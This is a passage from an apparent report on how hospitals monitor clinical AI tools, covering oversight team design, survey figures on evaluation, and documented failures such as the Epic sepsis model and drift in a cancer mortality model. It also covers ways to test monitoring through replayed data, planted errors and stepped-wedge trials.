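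*A toolbox for surfacing health equity harms and biases in large language models* (Pfohl et al., 2024) provides the best-known evidence on the effect of reviewers' backgrounds. Physicians, health equity experts and consumers rated the same answers from a language model, and the groups differed in their judgments of bias. A hospital that asked only physicians could therefore get a different error rate from one that asked its patients. The study doesn't establish whose ratings were right. It also doesn't separate differences in discipline from differences in background, because equity experts have their own discipline and consumers differ from physicians in both training and background.

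Averaging ratings from different groups of reviewers would be a mistake. If physicians object to five of 100 answers and consumers object to 20, the average of 12.5 describes neither group. The team learns most by reading the answers that only one group disliked.

Reviewers' backgrounds can also matter in practice. If the invented hospital's message drafter tells a patient to take a tablet "once a day", a reviewer who grew up speaking Spanish may notice that a patient could read "once" as the Spanish word for eleven. No accuracy figure would include this error, because the English sentence is correct.

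A team with varied backgrounds still has to check performance separately for each group of patients. Joyce and colleagues warn that models for sepsis and similar risks can underestimate the danger to non-white patients, which leads to fewer alerts and later treatment. A Black nurse on the review team could not see that pattern from the patients on her own ward, but she might be the person who insists on calculating each group's figures.

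Hospitals lack good evidence that either kind of diversity makes monitoring more effective. The July review by El Arab and colleagues found no prospective trials of any kind. Researchers could compare mixed and uniform teams on stored data, the same way they could compare monitoring screens. Until they do, the argument for mixed disciplines is strongest for faults that cross departments, such as the lactate fault.

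### What authority the team needs

A well-chosen team is of little use if it can only write reports. *Keeping an Eye on AI* warns that badly designed oversight makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the power to do so, which creates an illusion of control. These people may then take the blame for failures that designers or managers caused.

The framework separates three layers of oversight. At the real-time layer, a radiologist corrects the AI's report on one patient. At the systemic layer, senior clinicians, safety staff and developers look for patterns over weeks and change the system. At the compliance layer, regulators and compliance officers enforce the law and contracts. One person can work in more than one layer. For example, a radiologist might override a result and also report a pattern of errors. A hospital's review team belongs mainly to the systemic layer.

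For each layer, the framework's template covers who the overseers are, what they can do, what they may decide, what they must do and what they aim to achieve. Its worked example is an AI that reads head CT scans. The right-hand column applies the same headings to the invented alert.

| | Head CT example, systemic layer | Invented alert |
|---|---|---|
| Composition | Senior radiologists, heads of imaging types, safety and quality staff, system designers | A nurse, a doctor, a patient safety officer, a human factors specialist, two patients, and a data scientist and an IT analyst who don't run the alert |
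| Competence | Assessing clinical risk, investigating incidents, understanding the AI's behaviour and limits | The same, plus enough training for every member to question a PPV |
| Authority | Change where the AI is used, suspend or restrict it, require updates or retraining | Restrict, withdraw or restart the alert anywhere in the hospital |
| Responsibility | Identify systemic risks, coordinate the response, make sure the organisation learns | Decide on each case an owner refers, then check that the change worked |
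| Intentions | Prevent future harm and keep the AI in line with clinical practice | Protect patients, even if that means retiring a tool the hospital has paid for |

The last row matters because people with the same authority can use it very differently. A manager who promised the board that the alert would save money has a reason to wait for another month of data. The framework also counts willingness to act as part of a person's capacity to intervene. A senior nurse with formal permission to pause the alert may still hesitate if the last nurse who paused it had to defend herself to three managers.

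*Keeping an Eye on AI* grew out of a 2025 seminar of researchers from computer science, psychology, law and other fields. They applied the template to hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and head CT scans. They found gaps in the oversight arrangements but did not measure whether overseers who use the template catch more failures.

### Keeping deployment and governance apart

Joyce and colleagues advise hospitals to have two teams for each tool. The deployment team includes someone who knows the clinical work and someone who knows the technology. It tests the tool locally, lists the risks and writes the monitoring plan. A separate governance team questions that work, can propose changes to the plan and reports to the hospital's main AI governance body. The two teams should share no members "if possible".

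The lactate case shows the reason for the separation. If the data scientist who installed the alert also decides whether it is safe to restart, she is judging her own work. Even if she is honest, she may overlook the assumption that caused the trouble, which was that a missing result is a normal one. Someone who never made that assumption is more likely to question it.

Separating the review of the alert from its operation has a drawback, because the people who run the alert understand it best. At the invented hospital, they investigate faults and present the evidence, but they don't vote on whether to keep the alert. A data scientist who normally works on billing has a seat on the review team and checks the analysis. Joyce and colleagues let hospitals decide which team monitors a tool after launch, provided everyone knows whose job it is.

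Chang and colleagues compare hospitals' arrangements with banking, where good practice is to have three lines of defence: the staff who do the work, a risk management team and internal auditors. The comparison is useful but limited, because a bank can employ separate people for all three, while a small hospital may have only one person who understands the software.

### The objection that committees are slow

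Critics reasonably complain that committees take time to meet and that, when many people are responsible for a decision, each can assume that someone else will make it.

In the lactate case, the fault leaves about 30 additional patients a month without a flag, or one a day. If the review team met monthly and nobody could act between meetings, a decision on the fault would take 15 days on average, and about 15 more patients would deteriorate without a warning in that time.

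The worked examples in *Keeping an Eye on AI* lend some support to the second complaint. In the hiring case, writing down each person's role and decision thresholds revealed that responsibility could fall to neither of two formally appointed overseers. Hospitals often have more than two. Chang and colleagues found that 74% of hospitals using predictive AI held several entities accountable for evaluating it, and about a quarter named four. A special committee or task force was the most common (66%), followed by department leaders (60%), while 41% named IT staff. The survey covered types of staff and committees, so it doesn't show how many hospitals could name the person who must act on a given night.

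*AI Governance in Health Information Practice* argues that departments should not share responsibility without defined accountability, but it also recommends committees that draw on several disciplines. A hospital can follow both recommendations by separating advice from decisions. Each system needs a named owner, as in the monitoring plan, who can get an urgent decision without waiting for a meeting. In the lactate case, faulty data are changing patients' scores, so the plan requires the senior nurse on duty to pause the alert as soon as staff confirm the fault. The review team agreed to that rule months earlier. After the pause, the team decides on the repair and restart, and asks why nobody told the alert's owner about the new code.

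This arrangement gives the committee the work that benefits from several points of view and leaves urgent work to a single owner. It fails if the owner is on holiday and has no deputy, or if nurses learn that pausing the AI will get them into trouble.

### How many hospitals evaluate their AI

National survey results look very different depending on whether they count hospitals that check any of their models or hospitals that check most of them. Chang and colleagues report both figures for hospitals that use predictive AI.

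| What hospitals say they do | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Check at least a few models for accuracy | 80% | 82% |
| Check all or most models for accuracy | 63% | 71% |
| Check at least a few models for bias | 73% | 74% |
| Check all or most models for bias | 44% | 57% |
| Monitor at least a few models after launch | Not asked | 79% |
| Monitor all or most models after launch | Not asked | 58% |

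The share of hospitals that checked any models hardly changed, but hospitals that already checked some began checking more.

Paige Nong and colleagues analysed the same 2023 survey and published lower figures. *New study analyzes hospitals' use of AI-assisted predictive tools* (McDill, 2025) reports their finding that 61% of hospitals evaluated their models for accuracy and 44% for bias. According to MedTech Dive, a trade news site, the 61% is a share of hospitals that use predictive models, not of all hospitals. Both figures are very close to the "all or most" rows for 2023, so Nong's team probably counted only hospitals that evaluated most of their models.

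In a later analysis, *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*, Everson, Nong and Richwine (2025) found that 47% of hospitals using predictive models in 2024 did all three kinds of check on most of their models, while 33% did none of the three on most of them. They found that 53% monitored most models after launch, compared with 58% in the federal brief. The difference may be partly because they included hospitals whose models are not built into the health record. Of the hospitals that did none of the three checks on most models, 28% were already using generative AI.

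Only about half of hospitals answered the survey, and each decided for itself what counted as an evaluation. KFF Health News' *Health care AI, intended to save money* reports that Robert Califf, then the FDA's commissioner, doubted that any American health system could properly validate a clinical algorithm. He and the hospitals could both be right if many of the evaluations were simple.

The survey went to the person who knew most about each hospital's health IT. Perhaps the most worrying result was that 18% of those asked about monitoring in 2024 didn't know whether their hospital monitored its predictive models after launch. A nurse at one of these hospitals who had a concern about an alert would have trouble finding out whom to call.

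The amount of AI to check has grown since then. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026) report in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* that 77% of hospitals used generative AI in 2025, more than double the share a year earlier. Hospitals with any of the 16 listed uses had about nine on average. The most common use was drafting notes from visits, at 73% of hospitals, and people have to read at least some of those notes to check whether they are right.

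### What monitoring costs in staff time

A thorough audit takes far longer than a routine check. KFF Health News reports that Stanford spent 115 hours over eight to 10 months auditing two models for fairness and reliability. That is about 58 hours per model, almost as much as five years of routine checks on Mayo's Control Tower at an hour a month. One person working full time could do 115 hours of work in about three weeks, so most of the eight to 10 months must have been spent on waiting or other work.

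A review team can take more staff time than the audit if it meets too often. If the invented hospital's eight-member team spent an hour a month on each of the hospital's 40 AI systems, the meetings would take 3,840 staff hours a year, or more than two full-time jobs. One two-hour meeting a month, covering only the systems with a new signal or a scheduled review, would take 192 staff hours a year. The team can also call in specialists only when it needs them, since a human factors specialist, for example, has little to add to a discussion of an expired server certificate.

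These hours come from people who already have other work, and nurses and doctors are usually the hardest to spare. If a hospital puts a ward nurse on the team without covering her shifts, she will soon drop out.

### What a small hospital can share or buy

Small hospitals have fewer AI tools but also fewer people to check them. Chang and colleagues found that 37% of independent hospitals used predictive AI in 2024, compared with 86% of those in multi-hospital systems. Larger hospitals and those in systems were also more likely to evaluate their models locally. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don’t always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says* lists reasons Nong's team gave for weak evaluation, including cost, lack of technical skill, no financial incentive and a belief that evaluation isn't required.

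Generative AI may make this gap more serious. After allowing for other differences between hospitals, Richwine and colleagues found that critical access hospitals, which are very small and usually remote, were 8.2 percentage points less likely than others to use predictive AI. They found no clear difference for generative AI, so the smallest hospitals are adopting the kind of AI that depends most on human review.

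Nong told McDill that hospitals with fewer resources buy models "off the shelf", which may suit patients very different from their own. Choosing between products is also difficult. Researchers at Yale needed several days on a supercomputer to compare six early warning systems, according to KFF Health News. A small hospital can use the results but could not repeat the comparison for its own patients.

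A hospital can share some of the work with others. Joyce and colleagues list networks in which health systems exchange experience, including the Health AI Partnership, the Trustworthy and Responsible AI Network and user groups run by the health-record company Epic. The American College of Radiology automatically collects results from certain AI tools, sends each hospital its own figures and can spot wider trends that no single hospital has enough data to see. *MN‐AIR (Minnesota AI and Informatics Resource) Hub*, by Nong, Schulte and colleagues, describes a state resource that does research and gathers materials for different kinds of health organisations.

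IHI suggests that hospitals without their own data scientists work with academic partners or outside consultants. Two neighbouring hospitals could also review each other's AI tools, which would give each a governance team separate from the people who installed the AI.

Local staff have to do some of the work. Suppose a hospital with 100 inpatients a month uses the invented alert. It would have about 10 flags, three of them correct, and two missed deteriorations. That is too few cases for a control chart to be useful, and even a partner with excellent statistics would not know that the laboratory had changed a code. But a nurse and a doctor could read the charts of the 10 flagged and two missed patients in about three hours, at 15 minutes a chart. They would probably already know about the two missed patients, because a very small hospital has to send many of its sickest patients elsewhere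 by ambulance.

That hospital could manage with a nurse who owns the alert, a deputy, a data scientist shared with neighbouring hospitals, and a written rule that lets the nurse in charge switch the alert off. It should also ask the laboratory to call the owner before changing a code.

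## Checking which combinations have caught real failures

Most advice on monitoring plans, screens and review teams comes from reasoning about what could go wrong. Documented failures can help test that advice, because published accounts often record who noticed the problem, how they noticed it, and how long it took.

### Two failures of one sepsis model at Michigan

The University of Michigan's hospital used the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns staff of possible sepsis. In April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, the hospital paused the alerts because nurses reported getting too many. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, later counted the model's alerts in four health systems, including Michigan's, to check whether the nurses were right.

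| Week, relative to the first COVID-19 case | Inpatients | Alerts per day | Share of inpatients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three weeks before | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| Week of the first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| One week after | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| Two weeks after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| Three weeks after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |

Alerts rose by 43% while the number of inpatients fell by 35%. One week after the first case, the hospitals' total number of alerts was still ordinary, but the share of patients with an alert was already above its range for the previous two months. A chart of that share might therefore have prompted questions at Michigan at least a week before the pause, although one hospital's figures would vary more than the combined figures for 24.

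Researchers disagree somewhat about the cause. In *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021) describe the alerts as spurious because COVID-19 changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. They report that the hospital's clinical AI governing committee took the model out of use. Wong and colleagues add that hospitals had cancelled planned operations, which left sicker patients on the wards. So some of the extra alerts may have been correct. The team did not measure accuracy, so its count can't settle the question. But the nurses' reports justified a pause either way, because even correct alerts can overwhelm a short-staffed ward.

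The same model also missed most sepsis cases, which the nurses' reports did not reveal. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested it on 38,455 earlier hospital stays at Michigan. According to a summary by the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI), the model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 stays that involved sepsis, or 67%, yet raised alerts for 18% of all patients. Patient Safety Solutions gives its positive predictive value (PPV) as 12%, so staff would have had to assess about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis.

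When the model missed a patient, nurses saw no alert that they could report as wrong. A control chart might also have missed the problem, because it detects change and the model may have performed this badly from the start. Someone had to identify the sepsis cases independently of the model and count how many it had flagged. The study covered hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019, according to HealthDay's *Clinical Benefit of Epic Sepsis Model in Question* (2021), and appeared in June 2021, 20 months after the last stay.

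The 67% also depends on the definition of sepsis. The researchers used criteria from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and from Medicare. University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* quotes a researcher who accepted that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but objected to its definition, which he said relied on billing codes alone. A hospital checking a vendor's accuracy figure should therefore settle the definition with the vendor first, or they could argue about the result for months while the alert stays on.

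### The mortality model at Pennsylvania

The University of Pennsylvania Health System uses a model that estimates each cancer outpatient's risk of dying within 180 days. If the risk is 10% or more, the model prompts the doctor to talk with the patient about treatment and end-of-life preferences. KFF Health News reported that during the pandemic, the model got seven percentage points worse at predicting who would die.

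The original study, *Performance Drift in a Mortality Prediction Algorithm during the SARS-CoV-2 Pandemic* (Parikh, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), analysed 237,336 visits and had a different, more worrying result.

| | January 2019 to February 2020 | June to December 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Visits flagged as high-risk | 35.0% | 28.2% |
| Average predicted risk | 13.2% | 11.0% |
| Sensitivity | 58.8% | 42.3% |
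| Visits with no recent laboratory tests | 17.7% | 24.1% |

The "seven percentage points" appears to be the 6.8-point fall in the share of visits flagged, which is not a measure of accuracy. Sensitivity fell by 16.5 points when the team used each patient's first visit in each period, and by about 12 points when they used a random visit instead.

Missing laboratory tests were part of the cause. In the later period, the average predicted risk was 1.5% for visits with no recent tests and 14.0% for the rest. Overall mortality had hardly changed, so many of the patients without tests were probably sicker than their scores suggested. But if the averages for tested and untested patients stayed the same, the increase in untested patients explains only about 0.8 percentage points of the 2.2-point fall in average predicted risk. Telemedicine may have contributed too, since it grew from almost none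 of the visits to 26.4% of them, and those visits had slightly lower scores. Parikh and colleagues acknowledge that patients may also have differed in ways they could not measure.

The hospital could have seen the drop in flags and tests within weeks, but sensitivity takes at least six months to measure because staff have to wait to find out which patients died. KFF Health News reports that a routine technical check found the problem but doesn't say when. The study appeared in March 2022, two years after the pandemic began. Parikh told the outlet that the tool had failed hundreds of times to prompt a conversation that a patient needed.

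The study recommends that health systems consider retraining such models. But scores at Pennsylvania had begun to recover by the end of 2020, presumably because patients were getting routine tests again. A model trained only on the months with few tests might then have been wrong in the other direction.

The journal version, *Performance drift in a mortality prediction algorithm among patients with cancer* (2022), reports that calibration and overall discrimination did not markedly decline. The calibration result is surprising because predicted risk fell by a sixth while mortality stayed about the same. The model could still rank patients well while more of those who later died fell below the 10% threshold, so a hospital that tracked only AUROC would have seen little sign of a problem.

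Parikh has since studied a risk score that the Veterans Health Administration uses nationally. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* compared 2016–2018 with 2019–2020 to separate slow changes in practice from the sudden effects of the pandemic. In an interview with HMP Global Learning Network, he said PPV had fallen by 4% over five years, which meant about 18,000 additional false positives by 2021. The model at Pennsylvania had flagged too few patients. This one increasingly flagged people who neither died nor went to hospital, an error that a hospital could overlook if it checked only for missed patients.

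### Breast screening in Scotland

Researchers tested Mia, AI software that reads mammograms, on the records of 55,916 women screened by NHS Grampian in Scotland between 2016 and 2019. The software had no part in the women's care. At the vendor's preset threshold, it would have recalled 47.7% of them for further tests, whereas the service recalled 5.0%. The vendor then calculated a threshold for the local mammography machines, and the researchers plotted each machine's monthly results.

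Mia's recall rate jumped on four of the five machines, each at a different time. The researchers checked the technical data stored with the images and found that each jump coincided with an update to the mammography machine's software. Mia itself had not changed, but it recalled between 8% and 13% of women a month before the updates and between 24% and 39% afterwards. The first human reader's recall rate stayed roughly the same, so comparing the two rates would have exposed the fault without waiting for cancer diagnoses.

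The staggered updates helped the researchers identify the cause. If every machine had received its update on the same day, a change in the women attending could also have explained the jump. For the same reason, a hospital that can choose when to install an update should try it on one machine first.

Separate thresholds for the two software versions reduced recalls to 13.0%, and Mia would still have flagged 277 of the 303 cancers that screening had found. But the vendor needed 35 extra cancer cases from after the updates to set the new threshold reliably. At the service's rate of about eight cancers per 1,000 screens, a hospital would have to screen about 4,400 women to collect that many. In live use, the hospital would need to rely on its human readers while it collected those cases.

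*Adoption, orchestration, and deployment of artificial intelligence within the National Health Service* reports that the work led to GEMINI, a further evaluation of Mia in a live clinical setting in Grampian. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* describes that study, which tested several ways of organising the work with AI. The threshold problem also arose with another company's software. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, researchers ran Google's mammography AI on 9,266 new cases at 12 NHS sites without letting it affect care. The software had done well on 115,973 older mammograms, but they found that the data had since shifted enough to require a new threshold.

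### Leeds and other monitoring in daily use

Leeds Teaching Hospitals NHS Trust has piloted the Federated AI Monitoring Service (FAMOS), which tracks other companies' imaging AI on a dashboard. Radiologists helped design the dashboard and regularly compared their readings with the AI's. *Insights from the FAMOS deployment at Leeds*, by Newton's Tree, reports that one site had more automation bias than others, and that patterns of image artefacts in the data allowed staff to deal with problems in how the images were made.

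The pilot is directly relevant because it combined statistics with case review, but the evidence is weak. The chief executive of Newton's Tree, which makes FAMOS, wrote the account. He gives no figures and doesn't explain how the team measured automation bias. A high rate of agreement with the AI would be as ambiguous as a low override rate. To measure automation bias, someone would have to count how often radiologists accepted the AI's output when it was wrong.

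The July review by El Arab and colleagues describes other monitoring that combined several methods. Rohren and colleagues traced their scanner-related false positives by comparing AI results with radiologists' reports and having people adjudicate cases. Cook and colleagues combined counts of use and technical failures with user feedback. Their responses included changing the rules that sent scans to the AI and replacing a model. Thomas and colleagues had consultants do a second reading, tracked patients who came back, and compared software versions. Schinkel and colleagues monitored a model for blood cultures in real time without showing its output to clinicians, and its performance stayed stable although the clinical context changed. Results like theirs are useful because they give staff evidence that a model can be left alone.

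### What found each failure

In the table, "outside study" means research separate from routine monitoring, even if the hospital's own staff took part. A dash means the accounts report no role for that method.

| Failure | Statistics | Case review | Clinician report | Outside study | Time until someone noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan: too many sepsis alerts | – | – | First warning | Confirmed the rise | Within 4 weeks |
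| Michigan: missed sepsis | – | – | – | Found it | Published 20 months after the last case |
| Pennsylvania: too few patients flagged | Routine check found it | – | – | Measured it and suggested causes | Published after 2 years |
| Veterans: more false positives | – | – | – | Found it | Not reported |
| Grampian: jump in recalls | – | – | – | Found it | Before live use |
| 12 NHS sites: shifted data | – | – | – | Found it | Before live use |
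| Leeds: automation bias and artefacts | Used | Used | – | – | Not reported |
| Rohren: false positives by scanner | Used | Used | – | – | Not reported |
| Cook: routing and technical failures | Used | – | Used | – | Not reported |

Three of these failures changed the share of patients flagged: the excess sepsis alerts, the drop at Pennsylvania and the jump in Grampian. A hospital can chart that share every week without waiting for outcomes or needing access to the vendor's model. The invented alert normally flags 10% of its 2,000 patients a month, so the usual three-sigma limits would be 160 and 240 flags. Flags rose to 300 in March because of the faulty monitors and fell to 150 in June because of the new laboratory code, so the chart would have caught both problems. The monitoring plan requires a check on the number of flags only after a logged change, and nobody logged the new code.

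A chart of flags can't show that a model has always been poor. Researchers discovered only by comparing the Epic model with an independent standard that it had missed 67% of sepsis cases. Hospitals therefore need at least one such comparison early on, as well as checks for change.

People also had to find the cause of most of these failures. The recall rate in Grampian revealed a change, but someone had to look at the image data to connect that change with an update, and staff at Mayo Clinic had to trace the missing troponin tests. This pattern favours combining statistics that detect changes quickly with people who can explain them. It doesn't prove that the combination catches more failures, because none of these accounts reports what one method would have caught without the other.

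### Failures that never reach the literature

The table can include only failures that someone noticed. Parikh told KFF Health News that he believes several algorithms weakened during the pandemic and that many institutions don't routinely monitor theirs. If he is right, Pennsylvania's model may be unusual mainly because someone checked it.

Publication distorts the table further. Most of the cases come from university hospitals or large public systems with researchers on the staff. A small hospital with the same fault might have switched the software off without telling anyone outside the hospital. The table also makes outside studies look more important than they are, because nurses, unlike researchers, usually don't write papers. A fault that a nurse reports in the morning and an analyst fixes by the afternoon will probably never be published.

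Incident reports and device reports could add some of these cases because staff can file them without doing a study. But if a database has 50 reports of false alarms and two of missed patients, false alarms might be more common or just easier to notice. The reports also don't normally include how many times people used the software, so readers can't calculate an error rate from them.

A hospital can estimate how many faults it has missed if it uses two independent methods to find them. Suppose statistical checks find 12 faults in a year, staff reports find 10, and six of those are the same. The checks found six of the 10 faults that staff reported, or 60%. If they also found 60% of all faults, there were 20. The two methods found 16 different faults, so about four went unnoticed. Ecologists use this calculation, called capture-recapture, to count animals. The estimate will be too low if both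 methods tend to miss the same faults, as they would with a patient group whose outcomes nobody records.

### Replaying old failures

A hospital doesn't have to wait for the next failure to test its monitoring. It can take stored data from a period with a known fault, run the current checks as if the data were arriving day by day, and record when each check would first have raised an alarm. The invented hospital might get these results:

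| Invented fault | Daily count of scored patients | Daily input tests | Monthly share flagged | Monthly PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broken feed leaves 200 patients unscored | 1 day | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Monitors overcount breaths | Missed | 3 days | 31 days | 31 days |
| Laboratory changes the lactate code | Missed | 1 day | 30 days | 30 days |
| New drug makes low blood pressure less dangerous | Missed | Missed | Missed | 60 days |

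The patient count, input tests and PPV together catch all four faults, though no single check does. The share flagged adds nothing if the hospital already runs daily input tests. It would be more useful for a product whose vendor doesn't reveal the inputs.

The hospital also has to replay data from months without known faults, because a check that raises an alarm every week would catch every fault but be useless. If 24 such months produce six alarms, the rate is about three a year. Someone should investigate those six, since one may have been caused by a real fault that nobody noticed.

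Hospitals can also replay old images through AI that reads them. Larsen et al. (2026), in *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, ran 117,709 Norwegian screening examinations from 2009 to 2018 through two versions of the same commercial product. With language model systems, a hospital also has to keep the original outputs, because the system may not repeat a mistake on replay. KFF Health News reports that staff at Mass General Brigham put the same question several times to a tool for finding research on DNA variants and got different results.

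Replay can't fully recreate what nurses would have noticed on the ward, so it tends to undervalue their reports. Four faults are also too few for a reliable score. Even if the hospital's checks catch all four, they could miss about half of similar faults in future. Testing the checks on the same faults that staff used to design them would inflate the score further.

### Planting known errors

Planted errors can provide more cases to check. Finlayson and colleagues list ways in which data can shift, and a hospital could use their list to choose which errors to plant. The shifts include changes in technology, such as a new troponin test or diagnosis code, in patients, such as after a merger, and in behaviour, such as a new set of standard orders.

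The safe way to plant errors is to work on a copy of the data with no connection to live care. One person plants the errors and keeps a list that the people being tested don't see. Altered notes should carry fictitious patients' names and stay in a separate review folder, so that nobody can act on them or file them in a real record. Staff should know that tests happen during the year but not when, because they would probably look harder than usual if they knew that this month's sample contained 10 errors.

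Suppose the invented hospital plants 40 faults, one at a time, and has statisticians and case reviewers look for them separately. It also runs both methods on 24 months without planted faults.

| Invented test | Planted faults caught within 30 days | False alarms in 24 months |
|---|---|---|
| Statistics alone | 26 of 40 (65%) | 6 |
| Case review alone | 14 of 40 (35%) | 3 |
| Either method | 32 of 40 (80%) | 9 |

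Both methods caught the same eight faults, and case review caught six more. The hospital should probably keep case review if those six were serious, such as missed allergies, but it could save its reviewers' time if they were minor, such as misspelt ward names.

Delay needs a fixed limit, such as 30 days, because an average would include only the faults that someone caught. A method that found three obvious faults on the first day and missed the other 37 would look fast. Staff can also express delay as the number of patients who miss a warning. The June laboratory fault left about one additional deteriorating patient a day without a flag, so catching it after one day instead of 30 would give about 29 more patients a warning.

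Even a perfect detection rate doesn't show that anyone will act on an alert. The hospital can test that with a drill. One night, staff send the alert's owner a signal marked as a test and time each step until the senior nurse on duty decides whether to pause the AI. The drill stops before she switches anything off. Staff might discover that the deputy's phone number is out of date, which replayed data wouldn't show.

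To test whether doctors catch errors, hospitals should plant them in simulations rather than in live care, where some would reach patients. Experiments have already shown that clinicians often miss false AI suggestions. A silent trial is another safe test, and Samantha Smith and colleagues describe one in *Meeting Abstracts from the British Society of Breast Radiology annual scientific meeting* (2024). They ran the Mia software alongside the usual two readers in Birmingham for eight months, then reviewed the cases where the software and readers disagreed and those that both recalled. Finding cancers that both had missed would require later follow-up.

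### A trial of adding human review

A test in one hospital can't show that adding human review helps hospitals in general. Researchers would need a trial across many hospitals. They could recruit 20 that use the same alert and start them all on automated statistics alone. Every three months, five hospitals chosen at random would add monthly case review and a short question to nurses about some of their alerts. After a year, all 20 would have both.

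*Long-term Effect of Machine Learning–Triggered Behavioral Nudges on Serious Illness Conversations* used this design, called a stepped wedge, to test prompts from a mortality model at nine University of Pennsylvania cancer clinics. All nine began with four weeks of usual care. Groups of clinics then started the prompts at four-week intervals, in random order, until all had them by week 17. The design suits hospitals that don't want to spend the whole trial without the new method. But more hospitals use the method in later months, so anything else that changes over time can distort the result. The Pennsylvania data, for example, ran until April 2020, after the pandemic had begun. The analysis of a monitoring trial would therefore have to compare hospitals within the same month.

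The main outcome should be the share of faults that lead to the right action within 30 days. If human review raised that share from 65% to 80%, the trial would need about 135 faults under each arrangement to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and more if hospitals varied a lot. Collecting 270 real faults would take too long, almost seven years if each of the 20 hospitals had two a year. Researchers could instead plant 14 faults at each hospital, for a total of 280, and report real faults separately.

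Human review will uncover some real faults that statistics miss. If hospitals counted only the faults they knew about, those with human review could therefore appear to have more failures. To make the count fair, an independent panel should search every hospital's records equally hard, without knowing which method was in use at the time.

The trial also has to account for staff time. If two people each spend 15 minutes per chart on 100 charts a month, they use 50 hours. Hospitals with human review might do better only because they spend more hours on monitoring. A third group of hospitals could spend the same 50 hours on additional statistical work, which would show whether the benefit comes from human review or from the extra time.

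Researchers should also measure false alarms, hours worked and harm to patients. The trial would probably be too small to detect a difference in deaths, because most faults affect few patients and most missed warnings don't lead to death.

In their July review, El Arab and colleagues found no trial of this kind. They note that trials of clinical AI itself are increasing quickly, but similar evidence on monitoring systems and the responses to their signals is "largely absent".
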